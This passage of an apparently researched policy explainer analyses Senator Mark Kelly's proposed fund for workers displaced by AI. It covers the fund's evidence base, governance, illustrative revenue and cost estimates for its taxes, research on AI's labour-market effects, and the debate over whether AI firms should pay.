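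The largest American trial of such help is Project GATE, which the Labor Department and the Small Business Administration ran in Maine, Minnesota and Pennsylvania starting in 2003. It randomly offered free business training and counseling to about half of 4,200 people who wanted to start or improve a business. Robert Fairlie, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2015) found that the offer had no lasting effect on business ownership and none on sales, earnings or the number of employees. Among people who were unemployed at the start, those offered help opened businesses sooner, but those not offered it caught up.

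People starting a business may benefit more from money to live on than from advice. Around 1990, Massachusetts and Washington State let randomly chosen people on unemployment benefits work full time on starting a business. Massachusetts continued their regular payments, while Washington paid much of their remaining benefits as a lump sum once they met certain goals. Both states also offered business training. Participants were much more likely to become self-employed. Their total earnings rose by several thousand dollars in Massachusetts but did not clearly change in Washington, where people earned more from their own businesses and less from employers. Only a few percent of invitees applied.

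Congress then allowed every state to run a program like this, but only a handful do. Elsewhere, a claimant who spends the week setting up a business can lose her benefits because she isn't looking for a job. Kelly's higher benefit would make the option of starting a business on benefits much more valuable. At $900 a week, the worker in the example would have $23,400 to live on for six months while she found her first customers, if the law excused her from applying for jobs.

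Displaced professionals may do better at starting businesses than the people in the earlier trials, since many have savings, specialized knowledge and former clients. AI can also do a new firm's bookkeeping and build its website cheaply. But competitors can use AI for the same tasks, and a copywriter who lost her job to AI would still have to compete with it if she worked for herself.

Help for existing small businesses is harder to judge because Roll Call does not say what the money would buy. A grant to a bakery that is losing customers might save jobs, while a grant to help an accounting firm adopt AI might lead the firm to cut jobs, though it could also grow and hire.

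### Who would decide how to spend the money?

The council overseeing the fund would include people from labor, higher education and workforce development, but press accounts do not give its size, powers or method of choosing members. Governor Stephen Roe Lewis of the Gila River Indian Community in Arizona praised the bill for ensuring "consistent monitoring of AI advancements", which could be part of the council's work. He also argued that Congress must include tribal governments in AI policy.

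"Oversee" can mean very different amounts of power. The trustees of Social Security report on its finances every year but can't change anyone's benefit. The board of the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which gets most of its money from a federal trust fund, decides which medical studies to pay for. Kelly's council would have little to decide about unemployment benefits if the law sets them at 75 percent of wages, but it could greatly influence the training, service and business grants.

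The Constitution limits Congress's ability to give the council that influence. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law must be appointed as an officer of the United States by the president, a court or the head of a department. Congress could let unions and universities suggest members, but not appoint the people who award federal grants. If the council only gave advice, the Labor Department or another agency would make the decisions, and the fund's priorities could change with each president.

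The council's members might also benefit from the fund's grants. Unions run apprenticeships, and colleges and workforce organizations sell training, so the groups on Roll Call's list are among the most likely applicants. Crow said that Arizona State University was committed to "helping drive the education and workforce approaches" in the bill. The law could require members to stay out of decisions about their own institutions, but they could still favor programs like their own.

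Roll Call's list of council members does not mention employers. Leaving them out would be a serious gap, because the most successful training programs depended on companies to say what they needed and to hire the graduates. The council would also need someone who can judge evaluations. Per Scholas and St. Nicks Alliance looked similar, and only a randomized trial showed how much their students' results would differ. The fund could avoid spending years on programs with no effect by starting with small grants, testing the programs in randomized trials and expanding the ones that worked. Workers who lost their jobs during the trials would still need help, which is a good reason to start with the unemployment benefit and job counseling.

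## How much could the taxes raise, and would it cover the spending?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what the bill's three taxes would raise. Kelly's office did not immediately respond when Roll Call asked how much money it expected each year. Neither the Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the effects of tax bills for Congress, nor the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates spending, seems to have released a figure. That is normal at this stage, because the budget office has to estimate a bill's cost only after a full committee approves it. The joint committee often sends its estimates privately to the member who asked, so Kelly may already have one. The Congressional Research Service analysis that Targeted News Service reported probably doesn't contain a new estimate, because the research service leaves those to the other two offices.

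Without the bill's tax rates, any total is an illustration, not a forecast. Under the assumptions below, the taxes would raise between $8 billion and $80 billion a year for the fund. The programs would cost perhaps $37 billion to $50 billion in an ordinary year, including repayment of the seed appropriation, and roughly twice that in a recession.

### How economists estimate a new tax

An estimate starts with the tax base above the threshold. Economists subtract the part that companies would move out of reach or stop earning because of the tax, and multiply the rest by the rate:

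- Money for the fund = rate × (base above the threshold − avoidance and lost sales)
- Net gain to the government = money for the fund − income and payroll taxes lost elsewhere

Avoidance is the hardest thing to predict about a new tax, because there is no record of how companies respond to it. The Tax Policy Center points out that an AI tax shrinks its own base if it sharply reduces the use of AI, so a tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. Kelly mainly wants revenue, so he should want companies to change their behavior as little as possible.

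Revenue from even a simple tax can be hard to predict. The United Kingdom expected its digital services tax to raise £275 million in the first year, but it raised £358 million, 30 percent more, according to the country's National Audit Office. Five corporate groups paid about 90 percent of it. Kelly's taxes would probably depend on a similarly small number of companies, so one company's bad year or successful lawsuit could greatly reduce revenue.

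The second line of the calculation accounts for the taxable income that other people lose because of an excise tax. The joint committee assumes that a tax like this doesn't change the total size of the economy in dollars. If Google pays $1 billion in advertising tax, its shareholders, employees and advertisers must together have $1 billion less in profits and wages. They then pay less income and payroll tax, and the committee usually estimates that loss at roughly a quarter of the excise tax. The $1 billion tax therefore improves the federal budget by only about $750 million.

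The fund might still receive the whole $1 billion. For instance, Congress credits the full fuel tax to the Highway Trust Fund, and the rest of the budget absorbs the lost income tax revenue. If Kelly's bill works the same way and the fund spends everything it receives, the fund would balance but the federal deficit would grow.

### Low and high cases for each tax

American companies and foreign ones selling in the United States took in about $259 billion from digital ads in 2024, according to the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry group. The ten largest sellers received about four-fifths of it. If the market has grown to $310 billion in 2026, the ten largest would receive about $250 billion. Exempting the first $2.5 billion for each of them, as H.R. 6335 would, leaves $225 billion. A 3 percent tax on that would raise nearly $7 billion, and a 10 percent tax about $23 billion.

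Revenue from the AI usage tax is much harder to estimate because few companies publish how much data their models generate. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month (a quadrillion is a million billion), up from 480 trillion that spring. Suppose all the large companies together now process 10 quadrillion a month, that a third of this is for American users, and that models write one token for every nine they read. At the rate used earlier, a tenth of a cent per 10 kilobytes, the tax comes to 40 cents per million tokens. It would raise $16 billion a year if it covered everything the models read and write, but $1.6 billion if it covered only what they write.

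Images could add a lot of revenue. OpenAI's users made more than 700 million images in the first week after ChatGPT got a new image generator in March 2025. If people made that many every week and a third of them were American, the tax would raise $2.4 billion a year on 2-megabyte files. It would raise only $240 million if companies compressed the files to a tenth of that size, which they could easily do. The totals leave out video because there is no good basis for estimating its volume.

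The five companies whose results appeared earlier (Alphabet, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) together earned $378 billion above a 10 percent return on capital. If half of that were American and the law taxed all of that half at 30 percent, the excess profits tax would raise $57 billion, about an eighth of what the federal corporate income tax brought in during 2025. If "AI firm" meant only companies like OpenAI or Anthropic, the tax might raise nothing while those companies were losing money.

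The table subtracts 10 percent from each figure for avoidance and lost sales, except in the high case for the usage tax, where it subtracts half. A 40-cent tax on input would be very high for cheap models. OpenAI charged 15 cents per million tokens of input for GPT-4o mini, for example, so the tax would give customers a strong reason to send it less text or find another supplier.

| Tax | Low case before avoidance | Low case after avoidance | High case before avoidance | High case after avoidance |
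|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital advertising | $7 billion | $6 billion | $23 billion | $20 billion |
| AI usage | $2 billion | $2 billion | $18 billion | $9 billion |
| Excess profits | $0 | $0 | $57 billion | $51 billion |
| Total | $9 billion | $8 billion | $98 billion | $80 billion |

The definition of an AI firm affects revenue more than any other factor. Moving from the narrowest definition to the widest adds $51 billion, about 70 percent of the gap between the two totals. The advertising rate adds $14 billion, and the rules on what data counts add $7 billion. The choice of definition might therefore determine whether the fund is a modest grant program or a major part of the safety net.

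The high case slightly exceeds the $75 billion in federal tax breaks that the same five companies received in 2025, by Ramzanali's count. If companies could deduct the excess profits tax from their taxable income, they would pay less in other taxes, and the government's net gain would be about $62 billion in the high case and about $6 billion in the low case.

A middle case, with debatable but not extreme assumptions, is more useful for planning. In it, the advertising tax rate is 5 percent, the usage tax covers only output, excess profits are measured against each company's four-year average, and a third of the American excess counts as AI profit. After avoidance, the advertising tax would raise $10 billion, the usage tax $2 billion and the excess profits tax $11 billion, for a total of $23 billion.

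### The $30 billion seed appropriation

The seed appropriation would let the fund start helping workers while the Treasury wrote regulations, companies changed their accounts and lawsuits delayed payments. The fund would then have to repay the appropriation.

Roll Call does not say how long the fund would have to repay the $30 billion or whether it would pay interest. Repaying it over 10 years would take $3 billion a year without interest, or about $3.7 billion a year at 4 percent interest. Over 20 years at 4 percent, it would take about $2.2 billion a year. The 10-year payment at 4 percent would use almost half of the revenue in the low case, about a sixth in the middle case and about a twentieth in the high case.

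The repayment would only move money between government accounts, so it would not by itself reduce the federal deficit, but it would stop the fund from spending that money on workers. Likewise, the deficit would grow when the fund spent the $30 billion, not when the Treasury deposited it.

Thirty billion dollars is a lot for a training program but not for a national unemployment benefit. Divided among the 12 million job transitions in *Kelly Releases AI for America*, it comes to $2,500 per transition. That would cover the $900 weekly benefit in the earlier example for less than three weeks.

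The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund is a discouraging precedent for a fund that starts out owing money. Congress created it in the late 1970s to pay coal miners with lung disease, using a tax on coal. The tax brought in too little, so the fund borrowed from the Treasury to pay benefits and then borrowed more to pay interest. In 2008 Congress appropriated about $6.5 billion to reduce the debt, but the fund still had to borrow afterward. Kelly's fund could end up the same way if its revenue were near the low case and the law required it to keep paying full benefits.

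### What the programs would cost

States pay roughly $36 billion a year in regular unemployment benefits when the job market is healthy. Those benefits replace a little over 40 percent of recipients' former wages on average, by the Labor Department's measure. From a starting point of 42 percent, each additional percentage point would cost about $860 million, and raising the average to 75 percent would bring the total to $64 billion. If states kept paying what they pay now, the fund would owe the other $28 billion.

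That is probably too low, because more people would apply and people would stay unemployed longer if benefits were higher. The rule of thumb from older American studies is that unemployment lasts 5 percent longer when benefits are 10 percent higher, which would imply almost 40 percent more weeks of benefits here. But the pandemic evidence suggests a smaller response, and the 26-week limit would cut off many of the longest claims. If people claimed 20 percent more weeks, the total would be $77 billion and the fund's share would be $41 billion, assuming states didn't pay for any of the extra weeks.

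A cap on weekly benefits could reduce the cost considerably. Without one, the estimate might still be too low, because benefits now replace the smallest share of wages for high earners, who would gain the most dollars from a 75 percent rule. Longer benefits in states such as Florida would also add to the cost, but much less than the higher replacement rate would.

The other programs can be almost any size, because Congress could limit the number of places. One hundred thousand service jobs with AmeriCorps-style pay and education awards would cost about $2.7 billion a year, before supervision and other expenses. Training 100,000 people at Year Up's $28,000 each would cost another $2.8 billion if employers paid none of it. With $3.7 billion to repay the seed appropriation, the total is about $9 billion. The fund would then need $37 billion to $50 billion in an ordinary year, before it gave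 any grants to small businesses.

| | Ordinary year | Severe recession |
|---|---|---|
| Fund's share of the 75 percent benefit | $28 billion to $41 billion | $68 billion to $99 billion |
| Service jobs, training and repayment | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Total | $37 billion to $50 billion | $77 billion to $108 billion |

The recession column is based on the Great Recession, when regular state benefits rose from a little over $30 billion in 2007 to more than $75 billion in 2009, or about 2.4 times the 2007 level. It leaves out the extra weeks of benefits that Congress usually provides in a recession.

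In the middle case, $23 billion of revenue would cover only about half of the ordinary cost. After $9 billion for the other programs and repayment, the remaining $14 billion would raise the average replacement rate from 42 percent to about 58 percent, or less if people stayed unemployed longer. That would be a big improvement for workers in Arizona, but well short of 75 percent. Covering the full benefit would require either a broad excess profits tax or much higher tax rates.

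AI displacement would add to the ordinary cost. If the 12 million transitions were spread over four years and each worker spent 15 weeks on benefits, with an average top-up of $380 a week, the fund would pay about $17 billion more a year. States would pay more than that for their share of the benefits. If most of the 12 million moved straight into new jobs, the fund would pay almost nothing extra. Kelly has described the 12 million figure both ways, and the difference in cost is almost as large as the fund's entire revenue in the middle case.

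### Would the money arrive when workers needed it?

In an ordinary recession, the fund's costs would rise while its revenue fell. Federal corporate income tax receipts dropped from $370 billion in 2007 to $138 billion in 2009, while unemployment benefits more than doubled. American digital advertising revenue held up much better, falling only about 3 percent in 2009. But the industry was young then and still taking business from newspapers. It has less room to do that now, so a future recession could hurt it more.

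Excess profits are even less stable than profits. The five large companies earned about $492 billion in their 2025 financial years, $241 billion more than their four-year averages. If each company's profit fell by 20 percent, the combined excess would fall by 41 percent, to about $143 billion. In the middle case, the excess profits tax would then raise about $6.5 billion instead of $11 billion. If advertising also fell slightly, the fund would have perhaps $18 billion in a year when it needed at least $77 billion.

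AI might cause a different kind of downturn, in which companies become more profitable by replacing workers. Supporters of a direct tax on AI use rely on this possibility. In an interview on TaxProf Blog, one advocate of a token tax argues that it taxes "something that would grow as unemployment grows", whereas corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. Casar's House bill goes further by tying its tax rate to unemployment. According to Fortune (2026), the bill would spend the money on jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care.

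The argument is plausible for a tax on tokens but weaker for Kelly's tax on bytes, which would collect almost nothing from AI that decides insurance claims. AI use can also grow quickly without causing unemployment, such as when more people make videos for fun, so revenue might rise in years when workers didn't need the money. The fund could save that revenue for years when they did, but only if it had money left after covering its ordinary costs.

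Profits from AI may also arrive too late, because a developer can displace workers for years before it owes much tax on them. Chipmakers and cloud companies are the main exception, since they already earn large profits. The employers who save on wages might be banks and insurers that none of the three taxes would apply to.

The $30 billion seed appropriation would help with a short delay. With no tax revenue, it would pay for the programs for about 8 to 11 months in ordinary times. If the taxes raised $23 billion a year, as in the middle case, and repayment were postponed, it would last between 15 months and a little under three years. In a severe recession, it could run out in about six months.

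### What happens if the fund runs short?

Press accounts don't cover what would happen under the bill if the taxes raised too little. The law would need to settle who gets paid first. If the Treasury came first, repaying the seed appropriation could force the fund to cut help for workers during a slump. If unemployment benefits came first, the fund would have to award fewer grants for training and service jobs, but people who had lost their jobs could plan around a steadier benefit.

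Federal agencies generally can't spend money that Congress hasn't provided, so a promise of 75 percent would not be enough by itself. Congress could let the fund borrow from the Treasury without a fixed limit, as it has done for unemployment insurance. States whose unemployment accounts run out can borrow from the federal government, and if they take too long to repay, their employers face higher federal taxes. A similar rule for Kelly's fund could raise the technology taxes automatically after a shortfall. This would protect workers' benefits, but the companies paying the higher taxes might be struggling too.

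Congress could also make up the difference with general revenue, which has supplied most of the roughly $275 billion that lawmakers have moved into the Highway Trust Fund since 2008. Taxpayers as a whole would then pay for part of a program that Kelly presents as paid for by the technology industry. There might also be less general revenue available, because most of it comes from taxes on labor. When a worker who earned $62,400 a year loses her job, the government stops collecting about $9,500 a year in payroll taxes from her and her employer, as well as income tax on her wages. If AI displaced millions of workers, the government would lose that revenue at the same time as the fund needed more money.

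## Should AI firms be taxed to pay for worker transition?

The argument for the bill's taxes combines four claims:

- AI will displace many workers.
- The companies that profit from AI owe those workers help.
- A special tax on AI is the right way to collect the money.
- The money should go into a dedicated fund.

Many people accept some of these claims and reject others. Several critics of the taxes want better help for displaced workers. Former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo endorsed the bill in a statement that Senator Mark Kelly released, praising its help for workers without mentioning its taxes.

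### Has AI displaced many workers so far?

The strongest evidence of displacement concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records for millions of American workers to compare occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. Between late 2022 and the summer of 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

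The economists compared occupations within the same companies, so a firm that cut hiring in every department because of high interest rates would not produce this pattern. But the pattern could come from something other than AI that affected exposed occupations at many firms. For example, technology companies hired many young programmers in 2021 and may have hired too many. The decline was similar when the economists left out technology firms, which weakens that explanation. The timing is harder for them to explain, because the decline began soon after the release of ChatGPT, when few companies had reorganized any work around AI.

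Two Harvard economists, Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum, reached a similar result with different data in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). At companies that had advertised jobs for people to bring AI into the business, junior employment fell roughly 8 percent relative to other companies within about a year and a half, while senior employment kept growing. The decline came mostly from reduced hiring, and layoffs of junior workers did not increase. If AI displaces people mostly by reducing hiring, Kelly's paid service jobs would help more of them than higher unemployment benefits would.

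Researchers who look at the whole workforce find much smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers to government records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had not changed the workers' average pay or hours by more than about 2 percent. This is compatible with the American findings about graduates, because a survey of people with jobs will mostly miss people who never got one.

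The Budget Lab at Yale found that by mid-2025 the mix of American occupations had changed only about one percentage point more than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread, and that some of that change began before ChatGPT. In the Tax Foundation article *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu relies on this work to argue that AI is behaving like earlier technologies such as the personal computer.

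Two studies from early 2026 found little evidence of widespread job losses from AI so far. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used records of what people ask the company's Claude models to do. They found no general rise in unemployment among the workers whose tasks AI already performs most. Young people were finding jobs in those occupations about 14 percent less often than in 2022, though that result was barely statistically significant. In *Firm Data on AI*, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 80 percent said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, which would be about a million jobs in the United States.

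Employers also blame few layoffs on AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 1.2 million announced job cuts in 2025, of which employers attributed about 55,000 to AI. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 55,000 people on an average day. Challenger's count is only a rough guide, because it covers announcements and depends on the reasons companies choose to give.

AI has probably made it harder for young people to enter some occupations, but nobody has shown that it has displaced workers on a scale that would require spending tens of billions of dollars a year. That could change quickly. Most of these data end in 2025, and AI systems have since become much better at doing long tasks on their own.

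Some forecasts are far more alarming. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The five years end in 2030, so it is too early to judge his forecast. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the Senate HELP Committee minority staff for Senator Bernie Sanders, estimates that nearly 100 million jobs could be lost over ten years, including 64 percent of accountants' jobs. The staff got that number by asking ChatGPT to predict which tasks in federal job descriptions AI and automation could perform. Even if ChatGPT judged every task correctly, the result would show what employers could automate, which is usually much more than they do.

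The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, estimated in November 2025 that existing technology could in theory automate 57 percent of American work hours, but said this was "not a forecast of job losses" (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Bloomberg Tax that he did not expect AI to displace people faster than the country could handle.

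Better government data would help settle the question. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Warner, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Letter Pushing for Better Federal Data* proposes asking employers how many of their hires, job postings and layoffs are directly related to AI. The answers would raise the same doubts about employers' motives as the announced job cuts do, but would cover far more companies.

Despite the thin evidence, supporters of the bill can make a good case for unemployment benefits. Congress doesn't need an accurate forecast of job losses to create a benefit that costs extra only when people lose their jobs. But the companies would owe the taxes whether or not that happens, and training grants take years to set up and are hard to shrink.

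### Where the figure of 12 million comes from

Senator Mark Kelly's figure of 12 million job transitions by 2030 comes from a single source. A footnote in his roadmap, *AI for America*, cites McKinsey Global Institute's July 2023 report, *Generative AI and the future of work in America*. The institute estimated that 11.8 million workers were in occupations with shrinking demand and might need to move to different ones by 2030.

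AI is only one of the causes in that estimate, which also includes the effects of online shopping, remote work, an aging population, federal spending on infrastructure and the shift away from fossil fuels. A cashier whose store closes because customers shop online is among the 12 million, even if AI played no part. The institute expected that by 2030 automation would take over tasks that filled 29.5 percent of work hours, or 21.5 percent without generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT. Almost three-quarters of that automation would therefore have happened without generative AI.

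The number is also less dramatic than it sounds. The estimate covers 2022 to 2030, so 12 million comes to about 1.5 million a year. The institute counted 8.6 million such shifts from 2019 through 2022, or 2.9 million a year. McKinsey (2024) later described almost 12 million American transitions as "in line with the prepandemic norm". Europe could need a similar number, but that would be double its earlier pace.

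The institute expressly declined to predict total employment and did not conclude that generative AI would eliminate jobs. Kelly's roadmap fairly described the figure as transitions, although it left out the causes other than AI. The estimate does not support his later version at the Brookings Institution, 12 million unemployed people. If 12 million more people became unemployed at once, the unemployment rate would rise from the 4.4 percent that Muresianu cites to more than 11 percent, higher than at any time in the Great Recession.

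The 2023 estimate may also be wrong about who will have to change occupations. The institute expected about 10 million of the 12 million changes to come from office support, customer service and sales, food service and factory work. It estimated that people in low-wage jobs were up to 14 times as likely to need to change as the highest earners, and it expected demand for technical and scientific workers to grow by 23 percent. The payroll evidence on young programmers already fits poorly with that last prediction. An updated estimate for AI alone could be much smaller or much larger than 12 million.

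### Do AI companies owe displaced workers help?

The bill's supporters give several reasons why AI companies should pay. Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, thinks they should pay for the harm AI will cause. Jim McLaughlin, head of an Arizona union local for grocery and food workers, similarly praised the bill for holding big technology companies accountable for AI's effects on workers. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, called it a "Big Tech tax" whose revenue would go directly to workers and communities. Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, is more concerned that a few people will get the gains while millions are left behind.

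Shirley's reason is the simplest, but losing a job to AI differs from being harmed by pollution. A factory that dirties a river harms people downstream without giving anyone a matching benefit. When AI reviews contracts for less money, the paralegal's loss is largely a gain for the law firm and its clients. Economists usually conclude that the government should share those gains with the paralegal rather than discourage the software. Some costs do fall on outsiders, since the government pays unemployment benefits and loses the taxes on her wages, but that is a reason to tax all layoffs, regardless of employer or cause.

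In his floor speech, Kelly relied on a different argument, that AI companies owe the public for the knowledge behind their products. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) raises a similar concern. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, by the law professors Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), goes further and calls a tax the best way to secure the public's position as "a co-owner of AI". Ramzanali adds that today's AI depends on decades of government spending on research. These are good reasons for the public to get a share of the profits, but they don't explain why displaced workers should get the money before, say, schools or writers whose books AI companies used for training.

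Critics object that earlier inventors had no such obligation. Companies that sold spreadsheet software, for example, did not have to support the bookkeepers who lost work to it. Muresianu thinks it would have been bizarre to tax inventory software in the 1980s or railroads in the 19th century to protect workers. The Bloomberg Opinion editorial *Taxing artificial intelligence would be a big mistake* (2026) makes the same comparison with electricity.

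Companies in at least two industries have paid to support workers threatened by new technology, which complicates this objection. In 1942, the American Federation of Musicians stopped making records because recordings and jukeboxes were replacing live performers. The record companies eventually agreed to pay the union a small royalty on every record they sold, and the union used it to hire musicians for free public concerts. An independent trust took over in 1948 and still pays for concerts. West Coast dockworkers made a similar bargain in 1960. Shipping employers put about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed pay, and in return the union let them use labor-saving machines.

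The record royalty closely resembles Kelly's plan, since the makers of a new technology paid a charge on each unit into a fund for the workers it displaced. But the musicians and dockworkers won their payments by contract, because they could stop production. Kelly's supporters have to persuade Congress that AI firms owe workers money without a contract. On the docks, the payments also came from the companies that used the machines, not the manufacturers.

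It also isn't clear that AI companies are the main winners. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created since 1948, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers through lower prices. If AI follows that pattern, the biggest gains will go to the businesses that use it and to their customers. AI companies could keep a larger share if two or three of them come to dominate the industry. In *Mark Kelly's government-heavy approach to AI*, a column about the 2025 roadmap, Robb sees no reason yet to assume they will, because the industry is very competitive.

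Robb also asks why Congress should single out AI companies, since they would pay more corporate income tax anyway if they became very profitable. Reason Foundation likewise calls the roadmap's fund "targeted redistribution". Kelly's supporters can answer that the most profitable technology companies now pay much less than the 21 percent rate. That is true, but avoiding tax on profit from groceries or video games is no more excusable than avoiding it on profit from AI.

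The best argument for a debt to workers is probably based on the country's choices rather than the companies' conduct. If Congress lets AI spread quickly because the country as a whole will gain, it shouldn't leave a small group of workers to bear most of the losses. Raimondo makes a version of this argument when she warns against leaving workers behind "as we have in the past". The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance shows that governments did this to workers hurt by imports from China. But on this view, everyone who gains from AI shares the debt, so AI companies owe only part of it.

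Raimondo has also tried a voluntary approach. In June 2026, she and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, founded RAISE US, a nonprofit that tests new forms of training with states and large employers. Fortune (2026) put its initial funding at more than $500 million. That is a lot for testing programs, but by the estimates above, it would cover the ordinary cost of Kelly's programs for only four or five days.

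### Is a special tax on AI the right instrument?

*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) gives the most careful treatment of the risk that AI will shrink the labor taxes that supply three-quarters of federal revenue. (The Asset, a financial magazine, puts the share from taxes on people and their work at 85 percent, but that figure includes income tax on business and investment income.) Following an argument by Diamond and Mirrlees (1971), Korinek and Lockwood want to tax what people consume and spare what businesses use to produce other things. They would accept a tax on a consumer's chatbot but not on AI used in a factory or laboratory. For now, they reject taxes on robots and on computing power, comparing the latter to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. They also favor taxing economic rents, which are returns above what is needed to attract an investment.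 Korinek holds an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the article.

By these standards, Kelly's excess profits tax is the best of his three taxes, if Congress can measure excess profit well. The usage tax would meet them only if it exempted business customers, and press accounts of the bill do not mention such an exemption. The advertising tax does not meet them, because businesses buy ads to sell other things. In the middle case above, the excess profits tax would raise $11 billion of the $23 billion total, so a little over half the money would come from the other two taxes, which Korinek and Lockwood would have reason to oppose or redesign.

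Korinek and Lockwood also consider a hypothetical future in which AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest almost everything they earn. Their tax advice would then change, because such companies might report little taxable profit, pay few wages and sell little to consumers. The government might have to tax the resources that the AI systems accumulated. This possibility is a reason to keep the tax system flexible.

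Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, are more enthusiastic about taxing AI use. They fear that automation will erode tax revenue, lower living standards and leave citizens with less power. They urge researchers to work out how to tax tokens at the point of sale. Such a tax would fit Korinek and Lockwood's approach if it applied only to consumers, but it would then miss most of the AI that replaces workers.

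Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center want lawmakers to choose a goal before they choose a tax. They cite a study by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner that complicates the fear that AI will shrink tax revenue. The Congressional Budget Office projects that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of the economy to 175 percent by 2056. Dynan and colleagues modeled several ways AI could affect growth, jobs and wages, and found that AI reduced projected debt in every scenario, by 39 to 49 percentage points. The reduction was largest when workers lost their jobs to AI and the gains went to the wealthy.

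So AI could hurt workers badly without hurting the federal budget. In that case the government could afford to pay for their help from general revenue, and the case for a special tax would have to depend on fairness. But debt would still rise in every scenario, so many other needs would compete for the money. Gordon and Patel propose raising more revenue from AI's gains by taxing capital income more effectively, for example through higher taxes on corporate profits and capital gains. By October 2026 there were enough competing ideas for Patel and Aparna Mathur to review the options and the stakes in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026).

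A higher corporate tax rate could raise the same money without requiring a definition of AI or of normal profit. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2024 that each additional percentage point would raise roughly $14 billion a year. Raising the rate from 21 percent to about 23 percent would therefore bring in as much as all three of Kelly's taxes in the middle case, and a rate of 24 or 25 percent would cover the ordinary cost of the programs. But a supermarket chain that gains little from AI would pay more, while a technology company with large deductions might still pay very little.

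Critics of a special tax also worry about growth. Bloomberg Opinion argues that slowing the adoption of AI would deprive the country of higher living standards and help its competitors. Robb argues that the tax would help China in particular, because it would take money that AI companies would otherwise invest. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that workers' wages can't rise without investment in better tools. It also argues that the tax wouldn't raise much money because its base is too small and too easy to move or shrink.

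The tax's effect depends heavily on its size. The middle case of $23 billion is about 4 percent of the $581 billion that a few large cloud companies may spend on capital projects in 2026, and a tax of that size would hardly decide the competition with China. The high case of $80 billion is about 14 percent, which might noticeably slow investment. Congress has taxed transformative technologies before without stopping them. It taxed railroads' passenger receipts during the Civil War, and from 1932 to 1951 it charged about 3 percent on electricity for homes and commercial businesses. It exempted industrial users, much as Korinek and Lockwood would exempt factories that use AI. Those taxes were meant to raise money, and Muresianu's argument is stronger against taxes that lawmakers design to slow a technology down.

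Economists disagree about whether a tax on AI would help the workers it is supposed to protect. TaxProf Blog describes an exchange over the usual view that taxing machines hurts workers by depriving them of useful tools. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that this view will no longer hold once advanced AI and robots can do the work without people. The economist Brian Albrecht replies that it holds until robots have completely replaced workers. Today's evidence favors Albrecht, since most workers exposed to AI still have their jobs and many of them use AI to do them.

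Researchers also disagree about whether the tax code already favors machines. Muresianu says it does not, because a company can deduct all of a worker's pay but has often had to spread the deduction for equipment over several years. That is correct for the company's own taxes, but Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) also counted the taxes that workers and investors pay. They estimated that taxes took more than 25 percent of the income from labor but only about 5 percent of the income from equipment and software.

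This is the best economic argument for changing how the government taxes AI, but it applies to equipment in general, and Congress could reduce the gap by taxing all equipment more or taxing work less. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, Restrepo himself has doubts about a tax on computing power, which would also make drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection more expensive.

Bloomberg Opinion and Muresianu propose other ways to help workers. The editorial calls for looser occupational licensing, bigger tax rewards for retraining, a larger earned income tax credit for low-wage workers and a better safety net. Muresianu would let companies deduct more of the cost of training. Both would change unemployment insurance so that employers no longer pay a higher tax rate after layoffs, because the higher rate makes them reluctant to hire people they might not keep. Kelly's fund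 would be an improvement by that standard, since the technology taxes would pay for the larger benefits without making hiring more expensive.

Most of these alternatives cost money, and a larger tax credit could cost a lot. The editorial suggests moving taxes from wages to consumption, but displaced workers would pay a consumption tax on their groceries. Congress would also have to pass any broader tax, and a tax on AI companies may be easier to pass. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 poll in which 64 percent of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. In a June poll he cites, 69 percent of working-class voters supported funding help for workers by taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI. Political groups commissioned both polls, and the June question was about a tax on employers, which Kelly's bill does not include.

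Unlike a higher corporate tax rate, a tax on AI use could raise money before AI developers make a profit, as the op-ed in The American Prospect argues. But Kelly's usage tax would raise only $2 billion a year in the middle case, which would not pay for much.

### What AI company leaders have said

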